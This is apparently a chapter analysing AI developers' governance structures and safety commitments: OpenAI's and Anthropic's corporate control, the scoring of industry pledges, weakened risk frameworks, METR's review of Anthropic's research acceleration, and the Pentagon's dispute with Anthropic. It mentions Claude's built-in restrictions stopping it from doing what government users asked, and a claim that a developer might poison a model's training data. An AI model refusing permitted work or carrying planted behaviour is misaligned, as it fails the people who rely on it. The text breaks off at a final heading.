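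### Public benefit status and the OpenAI board

A company can make a promise harder to revoke by building it into its legal structure. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by the company's legal advisers published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

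Public benefit corporation status allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but hardly forces them to. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that members of the public cannot sue if directors neglect the mission. Only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth, can sue, and courts usually defer to the directors' business judgment. A strategic company would lose little by adopting the status, so it is weak evidence of sincerity.

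OpenAI originally had a stronger arrangement, in which a nonprofit's board controlled the business and could dismiss its chief executive. The board dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, a major investor that had offered them jobs, as Fan and Nguyen (2025) recount in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*. Although the board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, he returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

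The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call it "amoral drift" when market pressure leads companies to abandon their social aims. They had shareholders in listed companies in mind, but the *Harvard Law Review* chapter argues that AI companies have more to fear from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers with large claims on future profits. OpenAI had protected its board from ordinary shareholders but not from its staff or Microsoft. The employees explained their threat to leave differently, accusing the board in their letter of undermining OpenAI's mission. They may have meant it, but they also stood to gain if the company prospered under Altman, so the threat is ambiguous evidence of their motives.

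OpenAI completed a restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the new public benefit corporation, and the foundation's safety committee can veto safety-related decisions. The directors could still dismiss Altman, as their predecessors did. In Gioino (2026), *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, Harvard law professor Jesse Fried argues that the people in charge are no more constrained than the directors of 2023 were. Nearly all of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, which he says Altman selected. He doesn't expect them to do anything drastic soon, but thinks a structure has to work for successors who may be less agreeable.

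Fried objects that such boards are dangerous to investors and can defeat their own purpose. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) compares OpenAI and Anthropic with the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided to stop licensing the brand to its Israeli distributor. After boycotts and the loss of billions of dollars in market value, Unilever gave the distributor permanent rights to sell the ice cream, the opposite of what the directors wanted. Fried thinks OpenAI's board similarly harmed safety, because Altman stayed while the directors and researchers most concerned about safety left. Two cases are too few to establish a general rule, but both suggest that a formal veto can fail if the people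 who hold it have little support inside the company.

### Who controls Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus for its stock market listing under a structure that divides control between a trust and the founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and can remove a majority of the directors. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, and they choose their own successors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot directly dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and would have to elect directors willing to do so.

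Anthropic's seven founders hold a single special share through a company called Founder LLC. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The founders decide by majority how to cast it, so any four can outvote all the public shareholders, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Under the plan described in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the special share will disappear once most of the founders have left, and the directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder.

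This arrangement protects Anthropic from investors who might want it to take more risks for profit, but it does much less to protect the public if the founders change their minds. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder held more than 240 million ordinary shares at the end of September 2026. Although the founders have pledged most of their equity to charity, they still have a large stake in the company's success.

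The trust's independence also depends on who can overrule it. As of June 2026, a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that this was a serious weakness, because Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Fried thought the same power made the arrangement workable, since trustees who feared removal would avoid extreme decisions. They disagree mainly about what the trust is for. A trust that investors can abolish may be good at preventing a crisis like OpenAI's, but it is a poor guarantee that the company will keep a promise its investors have come to regret.

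The founders matter more than outside investors under the share structure in the prospectus. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive a special class of voting shares, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. This gives more influence to employees who have given up some personal gain, but they, like the founders, may still want their charities to receive as much as possible.

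The trustees' expertise is another concern. Business ethics professor Ewan Kingston noted in mid-2026 that only three trustees remained: global health leader Neil "Buddy" Shah, Richard Fontaine and Ben Bernanke. He thought they might understand foreign policy and economic disruption well but have less expertise in keeping AI systems under human control. Mowshowitz similarly expects the trust to be a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. If he is right, the trust could catch a reckless executive but miss a technical danger that Anthropic's staff had underestimated.

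It is also unclear who would hold the trustees to their duty. Anthropic's legal advisers say that the company can sue them, and so can shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls this a curious choice for a body meant to restrain the pursuit of profit. Shareholders might sue a trustee who cost them money, but they would have little reason to sue one who let the company release an unsafe but profitable model.

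## How companies kept and changed their commitments

### Scoring the White House promises

The sixteen companies that eventually signed the 2023 White House pledge made eight promises but, with one exception, did not promise to show that they had kept them. Wang and colleagues therefore scored each company only on what it had chosen to publish by the end of 2024. They split the promises into 30 indicators based on the pledge's wording, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. Two scorers independently gave each company a 1 or a 0 on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

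OpenAI came first, with 25 of the 30 points (83%). Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. These six were also the only members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and they averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten. Apple, which signed a year after the others, came last with 13%. Companies that signed in July 2023 did better than those that signed in September, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the pledge more closely. If so, the pledge partly described what those companies were already doing. Nobody scored the companies before they signed, so the scores don't measure how much any of them changed.

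Companies scored lowest on their promise to protect their model weights. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another, apparently because Palantir, a data analysis company, has a zero in the text and full marks in the table. The next lowest score was 34%, for the promise to reward outsiders who report flaws. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. The best result, 92% for marking AI-generated content, is inflated because half the companies made no audio or image models and most of those companies got the points by default.

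A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. It may guard its model weights well but not disclose how, because a description of the defenses would help a thief. The exception is the promise to report publicly on what models can do and how the company tested them, which a company breaks if it publishes nothing. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had published safety evaluations of their flagship models that satisfied the scorers. The lack of such evaluations from the other eleven companies is stronger evidence against them than their low scores for security.

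The scores can also be too high. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. In mid-2024, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Microsoft's reward program for finding flaws excluded jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Wang and colleagues, using evidence that extended a few months later, still gave Microsoft full marks for the related promise. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that the promise was so vague that a program excluding many problems with models arguably complied with it.

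The pledge did badly on the first two tests of sincerity because it was vague and hard for outsiders to check. The White House shares the blame because it chose the wording. Several people who spoke to Transformer defended the pledge as a good first step that was faster than legislation and let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules.

### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul pledge was easier to check because it had a deadline. Companies had to publish their risk thresholds before a summit in France in early 2025, according to a summary by the law firm Freshfields. Shortly after that summit, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that most of the pledge's original sixteen signatories had not fully kept it. The group named Meta, Mistral and xAI among them in a press release carried in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

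Compliance improved later. By the end of 2025, four more companies had joined and only six of the twenty signatories had published nothing, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Those six included France's Mistral and China's Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight signatories, including all three Chinese ones, as having broken the promise.

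The *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025, the year of the deadline. This timing is some of the best evidence that a voluntary promise changed what AI companies did. Companies probably kept the promise partly because anyone could check whether a framework existed.

The quality of the document was much harder to judge. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The central promise at Seoul was to define intolerable risk, but no company scored as high as 25% for stating how much risk it would accept in terms that outsiders could verify. Low scores are partly to be expected in a young field. But a company that adopted the best practice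 of each of its peers would have scored 54%, so better frameworks were possible at the time.

These scores measure written frameworks, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests. The Emirati company G42 scored higher on governance than Google DeepMind or Meta, perhaps because a company far from the frontier can promise a lot without expecting to have to act on it.

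### Rewriting the rules

Several companies have since rewritten their promises, and the changes mostly gave them more freedom:

| Document | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AI principles, 2018 and February 2025 | No weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" | No list of excluded uses; oversight in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" |
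| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, December 2023 and April 2025 | Release only models rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards | If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" |
| xAI's risk framework, February and August 2025 | Would notify law enforcement "immediately" | "we may notify" |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, versions 2 and 3 | The safety case "will be updated" | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
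| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, September 2023 and February 2026 | Would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind | No promise to pause alone; a delay only if Anthropic leads the field and sees a significant risk of catastrophe |

Two Google executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, explained the company's change in a blog post. They pointed to a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead AI development, and that companies and governments should work together on goals including national security. Human Rights Watch called an industry leader's decision to abandon its own red lines a worrying shift. Margaret Mitchell, who once helped lead Google's AI ethics team, said Google would now probably work on technology that can kill people. Google's argument is at least a reason to reconsider a ban on weapons,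 but it does much less to explain why the company also dropped its promise to avoid surveillance that violates international norms.

OpenAI attached conditions to its new clause. Before relaxing a safeguard because of a rival, it said it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments. He noticed that the new framework no longer required safety tests for some modified versions of a model, and that OpenAI had left this out of its list of changes.

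Other developers had similar clauses. Anthropic's policy at the time let it lower its required safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. The third version of Google DeepMind's policy lets the company consider how much risk a release would add to what competitors have already created. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a threat.

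Each clause is reasonable for one company, because a safeguard does little good if an attacker can use a rival's model. But when every company has such a clause, one developer may drop a safeguard, a second may weaken its own in response, and a third can then cite both to justify doing the same. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that standards could fall together in this way, though it also cites the Frontier Model Forum's argument that fixed thresholds would put careful companies at a disadvantage. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would slow such a decline but not stop it.

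The same assessment found no clear justification for several of the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one danger level as AI that substantially speeds up AI research "(e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". It later replaced the number and dates with "historical rates". The change may reflect something Google DeepMind learned, but outsiders cannot tell, and it is now harder for them to tell when a model has reached that level. California can now fine developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less.

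### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its original policy, Anthropic made the strongest promise of the group. If it could not put in place the safeguards required for a more dangerous model, it would stop training such models until it could. The promise appealed to people worried about a race between developers because it didn't depend on what anyone else did.

In May 2025, days before Anthropic first activated its stricter safeguards, it narrowed the security standard that went with them. Under the new version, the company no longer had to prevent certain sophisticated insiders from stealing model weights. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, criticized Anthropic for weakening the requirement just before it took effect.

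The third version of the policy, in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic said the tests for dangerous abilities had turned out to be ambiguous, so it was often unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold. It also said that governments had not moved toward regulation as it had hoped, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards planned for the most capable models without help from the rest of the industry or the state. It could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to be sure of complying, it said, but this would have defeated the policy's purpose. The company also argued that if only careful developers paused, careless ones would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself while competitors were racing ahead.

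Chris Painter of METR saw the change as more evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He also worried that, without firm thresholds, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

Anthropic explained itself at much greater length than xAI or Google DeepMind did, and its argument about careless rivals is serious. But it could have made the same argument in 2023, when it made the promise and already had competitors. The difference by 2026 was that its models were closer to the thresholds, so keeping the promise was more likely to set the company back. The remaining promise applies when Anthropic is ahead, which is when slowing down would hurt it least. A delay by the leader may also do the most good, since others are trying to catch up with it. Either way, Anthropic's leaders judge for themselves whether the company is ahead and how large the risk is.

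All these companies changed their promises on their own authority, so their commitments fail the third test, that a commitment be hard to revoke. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six ways of governing AI and says voluntary commitments have the weakest design. He included them because he thinks they are the rules that govern the most capable systems in practice.

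### Who decides that a model has crossed a threshold

Even a threshold that never changes depends on someone, usually the developer, saying honestly when a model has reached it. OpenAI's framework makes its leadership responsible for "all final decisions, including accepting residual risks". The best documented case of a company applying such a threshold to itself involves Anthropic's threshold for AI that helps to build better AI.

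If a model speeds up research, the next model arrives sooner and may speed up research even more, which leaves less time to check that each one is safe. Anthropic drew its line at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. By then, as 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains, it plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its own AI development. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI keeps improving AI.)

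Anthropic concluded in a February 2026 report that the risk from automated research was low. METR (2026) reviewed the report that May and did not think it adequately supported this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, and METR thought the small sample and the framing of the questions made the results weak evidence of the overall risk. Anthropic then changed the threshold, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the updated version among the changes to its policy.

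*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. According to the public version, AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but also called a speedup above two "plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

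METR then spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed around fifteen key staff. In November 2026 it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmark results had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research.

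The nonprofit METR agreed in a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risk from the models available in July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. It also judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further and wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed.

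Nothing here suggests that Anthropic invented a number, and the public report was correct that 1.97 is less than two. But readers of the public version would have been reassured, without learning from the private version that the company was close to its line and possibly over it. Anthropic had an uncertain estimate and a choice of how to describe it, so a conflict of interest could affect the report without any dishonesty.

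METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive. He added that publishing them might show others how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

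Both reasons are plausible, and either would lead to the same redactions. The case therefore resembles Alder's support for a law that also burdens its rival. One way to resolve this would be to show the full report to someone other than competitors or the public. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena it.

Anthropic deserves some credit on the second test, because it invited METR in, gave it the private report and let it publish its criticisms. The terms also improved during the year. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, although Anthropic removed nothing. For the November assessment, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions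 and to say whether its own findings depended on them. METR takes no payment for its work, but the companies it evaluates give it access to models, and it could not have done this study without Anthropic's consent.

On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended stock market filing that it had met the threshold. The threshold covers both expected and observed acceleration, and Anthropic said it was relying on its expectations and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The admission, made nine days before its shares began trading, could have worried investors, but many would also have been pleased to hear that the company's research was speeding up, so it is weak evidence of candor. The earlier policy would have required Anthropic to stop at such a point if it lacked the required safeguards, whereas the third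 version uses the threshold to identify which precautions the company planned to have in place.

### Promises that cost something

The fourth test is whether a company kept its commitment when doing so hurt the company, and there are few clear examples. In October 2018, Google stopped competing for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its new AI principles. It also said it lacked some of the required government certifications, so it might not have won anyway. OpenAI's decision to hold back Astra 6.1 in September 2026 may be another example, though it came just before the White House meeting on self-regulation. Anthropic's refusal to drop certain limits on military use is probably the most expensive example.

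Companies withdrew other promises before keeping them required much sacrifice. Google abandoned its pledge on weapons as military demand for AI was growing, and Anthropic gave up its promise to pause before the promise had ever stopped it from training a model. A strategic company would behave this way, but so would a sincere company that had changed its mind about what was useful. The sincere company would probably change its mind at about the same time, when the practical difficulties became clear.

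There is less evidence on the fifth test, whether a company's lobbying matches its commitments. In its old clause on lowering safeguards to match a rival, Anthropic said that if it lowered them, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Its later support for California's law on safety frameworks is consistent with that promise. Most other commitments don't mention lobbying.

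### A precedent from the chemical industry

AI companies' safety promises are too recent to show what such promises achieve over a decade, but the chemical industry has a longer record. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the industry's reputation collapsed. The main American trade association responded a few years later with Responsible Care, a set of codes on matters such as pollution prevention and emergency planning. Members had to adopt the codes, but the association did not punish those who failed to follow them.

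Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Supporters of such programs expected members to copy good practice from one another and shame the laggards, while skeptics expected some companies to join for the reputation and do nothing. King and Lenox used American factories' reports to a federal inventory of toxic chemical releases to calculate how much each plant polluted compared with others of similar size in the same industry. They followed members and non-members from 1987 to 1996.

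Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join. Members improved no faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company that ignores the rules gains the same reputation as one that pays to follow them.

In two later papers, both from 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that plants in the program polluted more than comparable plants outside it but had considerably fewer accidents. One explanation is that an explosion damages the company responsible and embarrasses the industry, while routine pollution attracts little attention. If AI companies respond to similar incentives, voluntary safety frameworks may do more to prevent a spectacular misuse of a model than to prevent harms that build up slowly or are hard to trace to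 one developer.

The comparison with Responsible Care has limits. Nearly all of the largest AI developers have signed the same pledges, so there is no good group of non-signers to compare them with. The AI companies that signed first also scored better than those that signed later, whereas Responsible Care attracted the dirtier firms. The biggest difference is that King and Lenox could test Responsible Care using emissions reports that the law required from factories whether or not they belonged to the program, while Wang and colleagues had only what AI companies chose to publish about themselves.

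## Anthropic's limits on military use and the US government's response

In 2026 Anthropic lost its business with the US Defense Department because it would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The government's response went well beyond ending that business, and two federal courts have reached different results on whether it was legal. The dispute is the clearest test so far of how far a company can set its own ethical limits when its customer is an elected government.

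### From contract talks to a blacklist

Judge Rita Lin's *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* (2026) describes the government's use of Claude. American defense and intelligence agencies began using it in November 2024 through the contractor Palantir. In March 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, started using Claude Gov, a version with looser rules than the public one. Those rules still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the department apparently had no objection. It granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

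That autumn the two sides discussed a wider deployment, and the department asked for permission to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up every restriction except the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for either use. A surveillance system built on Claude might collect far more than anyone intended and so break privacy laws, and an autonomous weapon's mistake could kill people. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also argued that AI can sometimes undermine democratic values. Anthropic knows more than the Pentagon about Claude's faults, so its argument about reliability deserves special attention, but its opinion on democratic values deserves no more weight than anyone else's.

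On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on February 24 and said the department would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, unless it agreed by 5 p.m. on February 27. Hegseth also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. On February 26 Amodei replied publicly that military decisions belong to the government, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept the terms. According to Anthropic, he had already told the department that he would respect a decision to use another supplier and would help with the transition.

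About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March the department sent Anthropic two letters, each designating it a supply-chain risk under a different statute. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

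### What rival developers accepted

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of these announcements, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised the same concerns. His January order covered all AI contracts, so a company that signed afterward would have had to accept "any lawful use" unless the department made an exception. A year earlier, Google had dropped the pledge not to build weapons from its published principles.

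By June the department had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic and was installing OpenAI's and Google's models on classified networks, MeriTalk reports. Anthropic's ban on using Claude in autonomous weapons could not prevent the military from using a competitor's model in them. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) lists OpenAI and Google staff, acting in a personal capacity, among the company's supporters, along with retired military officers, 149 former judges and several technology trade associations.

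### Two statutes and two rulings

Both statutes let the department exclude a supplier without the usual procedures for banning a contractor, but they define the danger differently:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
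| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Lawful, by two to one, September 25, 2026 |
| Did the court require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did it find retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |

Lin decided the San Francisco case. When she temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, she explained that § 3252 is aimed at covert acts such as hacking, and that a supplier that openly insists on its contract terms is not behaving like a saboteur. The department relied on a memo in which Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, warned that the company might poison Claude's training data or alter the model. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not dispute, that it could not access or change Claude once the model was running on classified systems.

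In her final ruling in August, Lin also pointed to contradictions in the government's conduct. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, which made sense only if the military needed the product. Officials had also continued to discuss using Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, for sensitive work. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and had not given the company a proper chance to respond beforehand. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

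Hegseth's ban on companies that did business with Anthropic had little to support it. Law & Crime's *Judge finds 'empty invocation of national security' was no 'blank check'* reports that a government lawyer conceded in March that the announcement had "no legal effect". When Lin asked why Hegseth had made it, the lawyer said he didn't know.

Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude's design when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The company's motive therefore did not matter. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the two judges saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" and said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other statute.

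The majority also had some practical evidence, since Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer objects in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that Anthropic had fixed those problems and that the government had abandoned its claim that the company could manipulate Claude after delivery. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updates.

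Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate", in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", should mean deceptive or subversive manipulation. Otherwise, the government could designate any contractor that enforced lawful terms the government disliked. National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay. The majority's reading fits the word "manipulate" alone, but it covers almost every software supplier, because suppliers decide what their products will and won't do.

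The two courts disagreed most directly about why the government acted. Judge Lin noted that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place from the start and that officials attacked the company only after it took the dispute public. The D.C. Circuit pointed out that the government had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and acted only after the company refused a contract term that officials considered essential.

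The refusal can explain why the department removed Claude from its own systems, but not why Trump's order would have stopped the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design a website, an example Lin gave. Lin considered those wider measures as well, while the D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion under § 4713. This explains some of the difference between the rulings, but not all of it, because Hegseth's two letters had the same date and it is hard to see how he could have had a different motive for each.

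The government's win in the D.C. Circuit was enough by itself to keep Claude out of defense work. Military contractors may not use Claude for that work, but the ruling does not stop other federal agencies from using it. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13, and the administration urged it to refuse on November 18, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Full courts seldom grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the D.C. Circuit probably will, because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

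The Pentagon has not softened its position. On November 20, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael said on CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that Anthropic's terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development. Those prohibitions would be much broader than the two restrictions Anthropic told the courts it had kept.

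### Who should decide how an army fights?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. The D.C. Circuit majority made a similar argument more calmly, writing that the president and the secretary of war must decide how to balance the risks. Voters cannot remove Amodei as they can a president who misuses surveillance. Friedman's complaint about unelected executives making public policy also applies here, though he was defending business against government.

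The military also needs to know that its equipment will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then cannot be sure which capabilities they have. Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the department to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. An officer under attack would hardly have time to wait for an answer. Anthropic denied wanting any part in operational decisions and said it had offered contract language to rule that out.

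Some of the worry about reliability applies to AI models generally. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called AI "a fundamental black box" when the court heard arguments in May. But the department replaced Claude with models from OpenAI and Google, which are also black boxes. Lin wrote that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in this respect than other such models.

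The simplest defense of Anthropic is that any seller may refuse a buyer's terms. A democratic mandate gives a government authority over its army, but does not normally entitle it to a particular company's product on whatever terms it likes. Anthropic's brief accepted that the department may likewise choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms, and Lin agreed.

Anthropic's defenders can also argue that "lawful" is a weak standard for a new technology. Many limits on surveillance were practical, because a government could not hire enough people to read everyone's messages. If AI removes that obstacle, a use may be lawful only because no legislature has considered it. Legislators should close such a gap, but they may take years, and a supplier has to answer its customer now. But a company could use this argument to refuse almost anything by guessing what a future law might forbid. The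 argument is strongest for a narrow limit on a product whose faults the company knows well.

The argument against a supplier's limits is strongest when the government has no other supplier. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put models on classified networks, and the Pentagon still used them to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, so its terms may have constrained the military in practice for a few months. But other suppliers were available, and when there are enough of them, one company's refusal causes delay and expense but leaves the decision with the government.

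A company that withdraws its product in the middle of a war does more damage than one that states its limits before the customer signs. Anthropic's two limits were already in force when it received the 2025 agreement, and the department, not Anthropic, wanted a change. However, the D.C. Circuit also mentioned a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation already under way. A military has good reason to fear that kind of uncertainty, though clearer terms could reduce it without removing the limits.

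### Refusing to sell and lobbying for a law

When Anthropic refuses to sell Claude for surveillance, it limits only itself and the customers who accept its terms. Everyone else may buy from a competitor. If it persuaded Congress to ban AI surveillance, the law would also bind OpenAI, Google and agencies that had never dealt with Anthropic. The ban might be a good idea, but it would burden the rivals that took over Anthropic's military work, so Anthropic's support for it would be as hard to interpret as Alder's. Anthropic also spends money on elections to promote rules for the whole industry.

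Therefore, Hussain and Moriarty's objection that companies which make policy do not represent the people it affects is much stronger against lobbying than against a refusal. Michael complained in his memo that Anthropic's terms would constrain the department "beyond what is in the law", but commercial contracts routinely restrict customers more than the law does. For example, a car rental company can forbid off-road driving where the law allows it.

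The distinction becomes less clear when companies act together. If every frontier developer refused to supply autonomous weapons, the effect would be close to that of a ban that nobody had voted for. The distinction also becomes less clear when a company publicizes its position. Amodei's public statement was meant to win support for Anthropic's position, so it was a form of political influence, although it did not oblige anyone to act.

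The government's response may also reduce other developers' ethical autonomy. They can still refuse military terms, but they now know that the government may respond by excluding them from its own work and from its contractors' defense work. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of § 4713, a developer could be excluded because of safeguards it had trained into its model, even if it had never criticized anyone.

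### What the refusal says about Anthropic's sincerity

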